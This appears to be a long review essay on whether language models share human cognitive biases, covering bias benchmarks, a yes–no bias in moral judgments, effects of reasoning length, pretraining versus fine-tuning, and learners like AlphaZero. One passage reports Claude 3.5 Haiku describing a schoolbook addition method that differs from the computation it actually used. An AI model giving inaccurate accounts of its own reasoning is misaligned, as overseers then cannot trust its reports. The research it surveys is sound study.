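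Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions that invite a quick wrong answer. For example, if a coat and a scarf cost $110 together, and the coat costs $100 more than the scarf, how much is the scarf? Many people say $10, but the correct answer is $5. The intuitive errors appeared as models got larger, then disappeared in ChatGPT. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 avoided them too. A bias can evidently appear and disappear within a few generations of models, so a result for GPT-3 is weak evidence about its successors.

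### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues chose 30 biases from a list of 188, mainly by how often publications on management discuss them. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management decisions. They created five tests for each combination of bias and decision, and gave the resulting 30,000 tests to 20 models.

Most of the scores were positive. Framing, in which a choice depends on whether the question describes gains or losses, averaged 0.41. Anchoring averaged 0.39, and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, averaged 0.33. Information bias, the tendency to seek more information even when it can't change the decision, averaged 0.54 and was positive in every model.

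Individual models varied widely around these averages. Anchoring ranged from −0.05 in WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 in Claude 3 Haiku. The bandwagon effect, or following the majority, ranged from 0.01 in Mistral Small to 0.80 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team found no clear relation between a model's overall bias and its size or capability. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread in a test of 45 models for eight biases. The models gave answers consistent with a bias between 17.8 and 57.3 percent of the time, depending on the case.

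On average, two of the 30 biases Malberg tested were strongly reversed in the models. People tend to leave things as they are (status quo bias), but the models tended to choose change. People also tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, and the models tended to do the opposite.

Malberg and colleagues didn't test any people, so their scores don't show whether a model is more or less biased than a person. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) did compare models with people, and the models generally did better on its bias tests. Their advantage was clearest for regret aversion, the tendency to avoid choices one might later regret, where nearly all but the smaller models beat people. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model struggled with belief bias, the illusion of control over chance events, and the "bias blind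 spot", which is seeing biases in others but not in oneself.

### Moral choices

The best evidence that a human bias can be stronger in models than in people comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the material included 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

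People often prefer inaction to action in moral dilemmas, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. In the group problems, the models were also more altruistic than the people.

A second study, with 474 new participants, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say no when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet about it. The wording also affected people's answers, but much less. Cheung told 404 Media that this yes–no bias was "quite surprising" because humans don't show it. A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to Cheung and colleagues, both probably come from the fine-tuning that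 turns a model into a chatbot.

The yes–no bias is clearly an error, because the two answers contradict each other. Omission bias is harder to judge, since some moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that correcting a bias also means choosing what to replace it with. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one instead, and neither option is neutral.

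Models of this period also answered ordinary survey questions differently from people. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models instead tended to answer "no", even where "no" meant agreement. Replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" in English questions increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

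The models' preference for inaction doesn't extend to every kind of decision. The models Malberg tested, which also included GPT-4o, preferred change on average in business decisions. Someone who knew only one of these results would probably have guessed wrong about the other.

### Three biases in one answer

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested whether newer models still have the yes–no bias. The study included 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with 20 moral dilemmas and different amounts of thinking.

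The method starts with a pair of questions, such as whether one approves of an action and whether one opposes it. Let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses the action when doing so requires a "yes", and p₋ the chance when it requires a "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model endorses the action 20 percent of the time when that requires a "yes" and 80 percent of the time when it requires a "no". Its stance is 0, so it favors neither side, but its pull is −0.6, which is a strong lean toward answering "no". A consistent model would endorse the action equally often under both wordings and have a pull of zero.

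A model's lean toward "no" could come from the word itself or from its position, since "no" usually comes second. Huang separated these effects by printing the options in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a pull of −0.91, close to the maximum. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B revealed another bias, a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6 Luna without thinking had a pull of only −0.08 on yes-or-no questions and would have passed an ordinary test, but with neutral labels its pull toward the affirmative was 0.42. A model can appear consistent on yes-or-no questions because its pull toward affirming cancels out an opposite pull toward the word "no".

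Every model had at least one of these biases in every setting that Huang tried, and the newest models weren't the least biased. Claude Opus 5 came close to having none when it thought as long as possible, but its views on the dilemmas were so firm that rewording could do little to change them. Rewording has the most effect when a model is nearly undecided, so a model can look unbiased just because the test contains no hard cases for it.

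Huang's study doesn't measure omission bias, so it can't show whether current models still have the stronger preference for inaction that Cheung's team found. Each of its comparisons is also based on at most 18 dilemmas, however many times the models answered them.

### More time to think

If models' biases come from answering too soon, longer reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan tested this on seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, using six biases from Malberg's benchmark. Each bias had five tests, and each model answered every version of each test ten times.

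Anchoring appeared in all seven models. Its average score was 0.16, a shift of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Across all six biases, the reasoning models' shifts were on average 0.03 larger than those of comparable models without reasoning, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. No model's bias reliably shrank with longer reasoning.

The amount of thinking varied over a narrow range, though. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only about 620 at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often went over the lowest limit, and each averaged more than a thousand tokens at every setting. The experiment is decent evidence that a few hundred tokens of thinking don't remove anchoring, but it can't rule out that several thousand would.

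Huang had the same problem with low settings. Claude Sonnet 5 did no thinking on 99 percent of its low-effort calls. When models thought at length, the yes–no bias often shrank, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, long thinking nearly removed the preference for the last option but left the bias toward the word "no". Thinking seems to reduce some biases and not others, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces anchoring.

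Kraishan also asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five tests, but only by about a tenth, and the drop wasn't statistically significant.

The study claims that most of the other biases ran in the opposite direction from the human ones. Framing scored −0.34 and loss aversion −0.59. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, scored −0.14. Escalation of commitment, which is putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent, scored −0.07. The availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, scored close to zero. Only the reversal of framing was statistically reliable, because each bias had only five tests.

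These reversals need checking because Malberg's team found clearly positive scores for framing and loss aversion with tests from the same benchmark. Kraishan suggests several possible reasons, including newer models and repeated sampling, but the difference could also come from the scoring formulas. Malberg's usual formula subtracts the second answer, normally the treatment answer, from the first. Kraishan's subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer but keeps the benchmark's multiplier, k. Unless k also changed sign, tests scored in the usual way would get scores with the wrong sign. Kraishan writes that positive scores always mean the human direction but doesn't mention changing k. The problem might not affect anchoring, because the benchmark's full formula can also measure answers from a reference point.

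The findings about thinking don't depend on whether the reversals are real, because they are based only on the size of each shift, not its sign. Even if the reversals are real, they aren't all errors. Kraishan points out that a model that chose the bet with the higher expected value could appear to have reversed loss aversion.

### Learning a made-up word

Loo and colleagues, at Brown University, compared how models and people learn, rather than testing for a particular bias. Both had to work out the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", from sets of up to five objects that differed in size, color and shape. "Wudsy" might mean "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". The learner judged which objects in a set the word described, then saw the correct answers before trying the next set.

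The researchers used 112 rules and compared the models with people who had done the same task in an earlier study. For rules that combined features of a single object, GPT-4 correctly labeled 98.7 percent of the last quarter of the objects, and people 93.2 percent. For rules that usually required comparing objects with one another, the figures were 73.7 percent for GPT-4 and 79.2 percent for people. Language models predicted human behavior on the task at least as well as the best earlier models, which had logical concepts built in.

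The resemblance has limits. When GPT-4 had to put its rule into words, the stated rule was equivalent to the true one in 44 percent of the single-object cases and in none of the harder ones. It did badly with "either but not both". The researchers had no comparable descriptions from people, so they couldn't tell whether people would have done better.

The Brown Daily Herald covered the study in January 2026 in *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*. Roman Feiman, one of the researchers, says there that models also display belief bias. The study didn't test for this, so support for his claim comes from other work, such as Dasgupta's.

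### Results by bias

The table compares the main results. "Grew" means the bias was stronger in models than in people. The scores from 2024 and 2026 use different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

| Bias | People | Models | Models tested, and date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive errors on trick questions | Often give the quick wrong answer | Errors appeared in larger models, then vanished | GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2023 | Shrank |
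| Regret aversion | Avoid choices they might regret | Weaker than in people, except in smaller models | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5 and others, 2025 | Shrank |
| Belief bias | Accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe | Still a weakness | GPT-4o and DeepSeek V2.5, 2025 | Stayed |
| Anchoring | Move estimates toward an irrelevant number | 0.39, later 0.16 | 20 models, 2024; seven models, 2026 | Stayed |
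| Framing | Choose differently when the wording stresses gains or losses | 0.41, later −0.34 | 20 models, 2024; seven models, 2026 | Reversed, if the later sign is right |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | 0.33, later −0.59 | 20 models, 2024; seven models, 2026 | Uncertain |
| Confirmation bias | Favor evidence for what they believe | −0.14 | Seven models, 2026 | Uncertain |
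| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in failing projects | −0.07 | Seven models, 2026 | Uncertain |
| Availability | Rely on examples that come easily to mind | About zero | Seven models, 2026 | Shrank |
| Status quo bias | Prefer to leave things as they are | Preferred change on average | 20 models, 2024 | Reversed |
| Omission bias | Often prefer inaction | Stronger preference for inaction | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, 2025 | Grew |
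| Yes–no bias | Little or none | Lean toward "no", later a mixture of pulls | The same four models, 2025; ten newer models, 2026 | Grew, then varied by model |
| Acquiescence | Tend to agree | Lean toward "no" | Several models, 2025 | Reversed |

The evidence that models share a human bias is strongest for anchoring, which appeared in both large comparisons and in models from several developers. No other bias in the table has comparable evidence from both 2024 and 2026.

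### Test items in the training data

The standard tests are famous, so many of them are probably in models' training data along with the answers. This can hide a bias, because a model may have learned that the quick answer to a trick question is wrong. It can also create one, because a model may repeat the answers people usually give. The disappearance of intuitive errors in ChatGPT could therefore reflect either better reasoning or greater familiarity with the questions.

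New test material reduces the risk that a model has seen the test in training. Malberg's team generated new business decisions around each bias, and the made-up adjectives that researchers at Brown used are unlikely to match anything a model has read. But once a test is published, later models may train on it. Kraishan's items come from the benchmark that Malberg's team published in 2024, and the models Kraishan tested came out in 2025 or later. Those models may have seen the items, although Malberg's team asked developers not to train on them.

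Huang kept the original wording of 19 of the 20 dilemmas and accepts that the models may have seen them in training. But Huang compares answers to two questions about the same story. Familiarity with the story should affect both answers similarly, so it can't easily explain why they differ.

### Sensitivity to wording

Models can also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the bias under study. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier claims about those judgments don't hold up.

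Malberg's team guarded against this by reversing the order of the options in a random half of the tests. Huang used 12 matched pairs of questions for each dilemma, and also had models answer in their own words, with a separate model recording which side each answer took. Nearly all the free answers committed to one side. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3 percent of the free answers and never recorded opposite choices. The free answers also correlated well with the tested models' ratings on numerical scales, typically at 0.87. Models therefore seem to have fairly stable views on these dilemmas that yes-or-no questions distort.

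### Unpublished negative results

Researchers may be less likely to publish a test that shows no bias. If 20 teams test for a bias that a model doesn't have, and each accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive, on average one of them will seem to find it. If only that team publishes, the published evidence will suggest that the model has the bias.

Cheung and colleagues reduced this risk by preregistering their second and third studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. Kraishan fixed the questions and test items in advance, adjusted for the number of comparisons, and reported that thinking had no reliable effect. Malberg's team published scores for all 30 biases, including the reversed ones.

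Even with these precautions, researchers are much more likely to find errors that models share with people than errors peculiar to machines, because they mostly choose which biases to test from lists of known human errors. The yes–no bias, for example, isn't on the usual lists, and researchers would have missed it if they had asked each question only once.

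## Where the biases of learned systems come from

Most language models anchor, and this tendency could come from the pretraining text, fine-tuning, the architecture, or chance events in training. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by swapping the fine-tuning data between models and by studying systems that learned without human text.

### What fine-tuning adds

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with fine-tuned versions of them. One of the biases they tested was the certainty effect, which is a special liking for sure things. It shows up when people face two choices like these:

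- $4,000 with a 20 percent chance, or $3,000 with a 25 percent chance
- $4,000 with an 80 percent chance, or $3,000 for certain

People tend to go for the $4,000 in the first choice and the certain $3,000 in the second. But if u is the value someone places on a sum of money, preferring the $4,000 in the first choice means that

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives

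0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

so the same person should go for the $4,000 in the second choice too. The two answers conflict however cautious the person is, as long as they weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

The bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option in the biasing version, minus the share that pick it in the control version. A certainty score of 0.67 means that making the $3,000 certain raised its share of answers by 67 percentage points. For belief bias, the score is how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when common sense points to the right answer than when the argument is about made-up things.

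| Bias | GPT-3, then two tuned versions | T5, then its tuned version | Mistral 7B, then its tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.19, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |

The pretrained models all scored close to zero, and tuning raised every score. The last GPT-3 version scored highest, possibly because it had reinforcement learning from human feedback, although OpenAI hasn't published exactly how the versions differ. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), training on human feedback can amplify a model's biases because it teaches the model to please raters who have those biases themselves.

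A pretrained model can also get a low bias score because it hasn't understood the question. Itzhak's team ran a third test, for the decoy effect, in which people become more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version of it is added to the list. Untuned GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the products were, so a decoy couldn't sway it.

Results from Mistral provide some evidence that fine-tuning may only reveal a bias that is already there. The untuned model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when it was given a few examples of the question format with unrelated content, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. The tuned version scored about the same without examples. The other untuned models stayed close to zero even with examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

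### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested directly whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They used two open models, OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and T5-11B, which has 11 billion. T5's fine-tuning data was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 kinds of language task, and OLMo's was Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants.

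The team chose these models because fine-tuning had pushed them in opposite directions. On valid arguments, T5's belief bias had risen from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's had fallen from 0.04 to −0.32. After fine-tuning, T5 was more likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion was believable, and OLMo was less likely to.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on each data set three times, with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg's benchmark. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, the similarities should instead be among models that share a pretrained base.

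The table gives the average scores over the three seeds for five of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

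Framing, anchoring and belief bias depended mostly on the pretrained model. All six OLMo models had negative scores for belief bias and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever data set they were tuned on. Loss aversion depended mostly on the tuning data, since both models had it after training on Tulu-2 and neither had it after training on Flan. The status quo bias scores are mostly noise. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three random seeds, so even the direction of the bias depended on the seed.

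With 32 biases, a few would follow either pattern by luck. The team therefore treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions, and asked which way of grouping the points fitted better. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap.

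| How the models are grouped | 32 bias scores per model | 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario | Six Llama 2 and Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By an algorithm that sees only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping the models by the pretrained model they started from worked better than grouping them by fine-tuning data in every comparison. It also worked at least as well as an algorithm that split the models into two groups without any information about their training. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning only adjusts them.

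The ranking is convincing, but the effect is small, because 0.104 is much closer to no separation than to complete separation. On average, models with the same pretrained base were about 11 percent closer together than models with different bases, and sharing fine-tuning data made models about 4 percent closer. Most of the differences between models therefore came from other factors, including the random seeds.

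The last column of the table is a check on six models that other groups had fine-tuned independently on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. Three were based on Llama 2 and three on Mistral. The result points the same way, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three. Even if the grouping by pretrained model were the best of the ten, there would be a one-in-ten chance of that happening by luck.

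### What the swap leaves open

OLMo and T5 differ in pretraining data, size, architecture and training task. OLMo was trained to predict the next word, and T5 to fill in missing passages. The experiment can't show which difference matters. Pretraining the same architecture on different collections of text would be a better test, but Itzhak's team ruled it out as too expensive. Llama 2 and Mistral have more similar architectures than OLMo and T5, so data are a more likely explanation for the difference between them, but their developers haven't released the data.

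Architecture can produce some biases by itself. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, a restriction called causal masking. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, this makes models sensitive to the order of the options in a question, whatever text they learn from. Huang found that models prefer the last option in moral dilemmas, and causal masking might explain part of that preference.

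The experiment may also understate the effect fine-tuning has in practice. To save computation, the team used LoRA, which trains a smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. When they repeated T5's own fine-tuning this way, the resulting model's belief bias on valid arguments averaged 0.10, compared with 0.50 in the original tuned model. The Llama 2 and Mistral models are a useful check because their developers adjusted all the weights.

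These models are small and old (T5 dates from 2020). Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, which could change biases that ordinary fine-tuning does not change. Kraishan notes a sign of this in the test of 45 models by Knipper and colleagues. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than the others but did no better on the other biases.

Even if pretraining is the main source of a bias, the model may not have inherited that bias from people. OLMo's belief bias on valid arguments ran opposite to the human one with both sets of fine-tuning data, so the model is unlikely to have copied it from people. Cannell's claim that models pick up human quirks by imitation requires evidence that particular errors in the training text produce the same errors in the model, and similarity between models with the same pretraining isn't enough to show this.

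### Heuristics without human text

Some networks learn human shortcuts without any human text. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) studied choices between two options, such as which movie to watch. Suppose movie A has a higher rating on a trusted website, while movie B won an Oscar and has a well-known director. Someone who considers only the most reliable cue, the rating, will choose A, while someone who counts every cue equally will choose B because two of the three cues favor it.

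The researchers trained networks by meta-learning, in which a network works through many problems of the same kind until it has learned a general way of solving new ones. They limited the number of bits needed to describe the network, which restricted how complicated its method could be. They didn't program in any heuristics. The strategy that emerged depended on what the network knew about the cues in advance:

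| What the network knew | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Which cues matter most | Decide by the most important cue alone |
| That each cue counts in an option's favor | Count all the cues equally |
| Neither | Give each cue its own weight |

The first strategy closely resembles take-the-best. In three experiments, the vast majority of people also used these heuristics when, according to the theory, they were the best use of limited computation. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people use heuristics, since that should depend on what the participants know about the cues.

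An earlier study, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019), applied a similar limit to networks that chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler with two slot machines. The differences between the networks resembled those between individual people. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes related work by Dasgupta and colleagues, who restricted the number of units in a network that learned to reason about probabilities. This network also made human-like errors. A network too small to answer every question well can do best by getting the common ones right and ignoring information that rarely matters for them.

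Meta-learning doesn't produce such errors by itself. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that training across many tasks pushes a network toward the predictions of probability theory for those tasks. For example, if a network trains on coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it should learn to predict a fourth head in a row with probability 4/5, as in the urn example. A network with enough capacity can get very close to that answer, but one with tightly limited capacity has to find a shortcut.

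These results are good evidence that a shared limit can produce a shared heuristic without imitation. They also address a practical difficulty for resource rationality. According to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, finding the best way to use limited computation takes so much computation that one of the founders of this line of research gave up on it. The networks learned the heuristics through ordinary training, without having to solve that problem explicitly.

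The evidence covers only a few simple tasks, and the researchers chose ones that psychologists had already studied in people. A network that learns to rely on one good cue isn't making an obvious mistake, and these experiments don't imply that a wheel of fortune would influence it.

### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it can't have copied ideas from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read accurately from the trained network's internal activity. Nothing in its training rewarded human-like play, so the rules of chess must favor many of these concepts.

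Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people don't have. They compared how its network represents 17,184 positions from its own games with how it represents positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the network's late layers, the representations of AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions. The raw positions from its games varied in fewer directions than those from the grandmasters' games, so a greater variety of boards doesn't explain the difference.

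To find a particular concept, the team compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from the same position. They looked for a direction v that involves few of the network's units and satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ represents the position in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the position in the worse one. The direction therefore stands for something that AlphaZero's plan maintains or increases. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program learn, and if it contained information missing from the human games.

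In one example, White can continue attacking a weakened black king with a rook, and most players would do so. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, studied examples of AlphaZero's concepts. Afterward, they found its moves more often. The study had only four players and compared them only with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. A system that learns without people can evidently avoid some human habits of thought, and people can sometimes learn to understand its moves.

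How human a network's concepts appear may depend on which layers researchers examine. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers.

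### Go programs with a blind spot

A system that learns without people can still make errors. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat programs that even top professionals normally lose to. The attacker builds a small group and lets the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. The program fails to rescue the ring, a huge group of stones, in time and loses it.

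Another program discovered the attack, but people can use it too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, beat several strong programs, including KataGo and Leela Zero, which had learned mainly from games against themselves. He also won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server.

A strong human player would see the danger and connect the ring to safety in time, so the programs' error is not a human one. Too little search doesn't seem to explain it, because KataGo and Leela Zero were examining an enormous number of continuations, with 100,000 "visits" per move. A more likely cause is that such rings rarely arise when a program plays itself, so training seldom penalized it for misjudging them.

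This is the kind of failure to expect if machines don't inherit human biases but have their own inductive biases. As Pope argued, though, training without human examples is much harder in fields that lack Go's exact scoring.

None of these learners was tested for anchoring, the human bias best documented in language models. Binz's networks show that a limit on complexity can produce some human shortcuts, but not whether it would also make a network anchor on an irrelevant number. The swapping experiment suggests that anchoring comes from pretraining, since it was stronger in T5 than in OLMo with either set of fine-tuning data. Finding out whether human writing is responsible would require training the same architecture with and without examples of people anchoring, then testing both versions for anchoring.

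## Whether the same errors imply the same kind of thinking

If someone ran that experiment and found that models anchor only when their training text contains people anchoring, the models would have got the error from people. But they could still be producing it in a different way, just as a forger uses a steady hand to copy an old man's shaky signature.

### The mimicry objection

Cannell argues that a model trained on human writing is a partial copy of human minds. One reader replied that learning to predict text often leads such models to reproduce human errors, but that the thinking behind those errors need not be similar. Cannell answered that writing is an incomplete record of thought, and that a learner with enough data can fill in the gaps, much as one can reconstruct a picture from a small fraction of its pixels. The comparison is limited because missing pixels are the same kind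 of thing as the remaining ones, while thought is a different kind of thing from writing. Even recovering every sentence a person would ever write would not identify the process that produced them, because more than one process could produce the same sentences.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that learning to predict people makes a system think like people. An actor can learn to imitate drunks without getting drunk, and will probably imitate them better sober.

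Predicting a text can also require abilities that writing it didn't. A nurse can note that a patient's fever fell overnight just by reading a thermometer, but a model that predicts the note has to work out from earlier entries what the fever was likely to do. Training therefore rewards the model for solving problems that the writers never faced, and human methods may not be the best way to solve them.

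The objection is most convincing for errors that some people make and others don't. A single model has to predict what both careful and careless bookkeepers write, and a good way to do so might be to compute the correct total and then adjust for who is writing. Such a model could predict a mistake as often as people make it, even though it had computed the right answer. The mistake would then come from the model's information about people and could be absent from its own reasoning.

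But one can also predict a person's errors by using their method. To guess where a friend will make a mistake in a long sum, one can do the sum the friend's way and see where it gets difficult. For a model with limited capacity, a human shortcut may be easier to learn than the correct method plus a theory of who goes wrong and when. A model can still copy errors without sharing the thinking behind them, but the argument doesn't establish how often this happens.

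Another of Cannell's readers looked for mistakes that a model couldn't have copied. The reader gave an older OpenAI model a Python programming session in which a was 5 and b was 3, and asked it to predict the output. For a divided by b, the model predicted 1.0 three times. It got the answer right only after the session included a request for the value of b. Python doesn't make this error, and most Python sessions in the training text presumably came from real computers, so training should have discouraged it. The reader thought it looked like a slip by an inattentive person. Someone else pointed out that 0.6, from dividing b by a, would have been a more human mistake. One example is weak evidence, but the method is good because copying is a poor explanation for an error that isn't in the training text.

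### Errors that people wouldn't make

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for the errors one would expect from a system built to predict text. One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't affect accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was improbable.

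The model apparently relied partly on what a message was likely to say. People do this too, which is why they overlook typing errors, but someone decoding letter by letter would presumably lose much less accuracy on an improbable message. In 2024 the team tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better overall, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may have changed greatly.

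*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) mentions a related objection from linguistics, that language models don't distinguish grammatical sentences from likely ones. English speakers can tell that "the violins forgave the soup" is grammatical even though they have never heard it.

Some tokens produce much stranger behavior. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that a version of GPT-3 responded with "distribute" when they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. The likely reason is that the name had its own entry in the model's vocabulary but rarely appeared in the training text, so the model had learned almost nothing about it. No person would make this mistake. But it comes from how the model takes in text, so it is probably as poor a guide to how the model reasons as optical illusions are to how people do algebra. The reader with the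 Python example found that error extremely unlike a human one, but had rarely seen anything like it in normal use, where careless slips were more common.

A model can also reach a right answer in an unexpected way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

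A model's description of its own reasoning is probably similar to what a person would write, and the training text contains many explanations like it. The description is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons as people do. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a decision, so a mismatch between a model's description and its actual reasoning doesn't by itself make the model alien.

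### The case for cognitive cousins

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argued on the Mindscape Podcast in 2026 that language models and people are "cognitive cousins". He thinks that many features of the human mind come from learning to predict, and that models have developed similar features because they also learn to predict. On this view, the likeness comes more from a shared way of learning than from copying.

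Sripada gives little weight to famous failures such as models miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Models take in words as tokens and seldom deal with single letters, so he doesn't expect spelling to reveal much about their main methods. The host, Sean Carroll, offered another example. A man who is 500 feet from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there, and the model's answer is to walk, although he needs the car there to wash it. Sripada admitted he had been about to give the same answer.

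His positive evidence begins with effects that psychologists discovered in people decades ago:

| Task | What people do | What Sripada reports for models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading "The horse raced past the barn fell" | Take "raced" as the main verb, then get stuck at "fell" | They show similar difficulties |
| Recalling a list of words | Remember the first and last words best, and tend to go from one word to the next | They favor the same positions and the same order |
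| Finding a green L among red Ls, or among red Ls and green Ts | Find it at once in the first case, but search slowly in the second | Models that process images show the same contrast |

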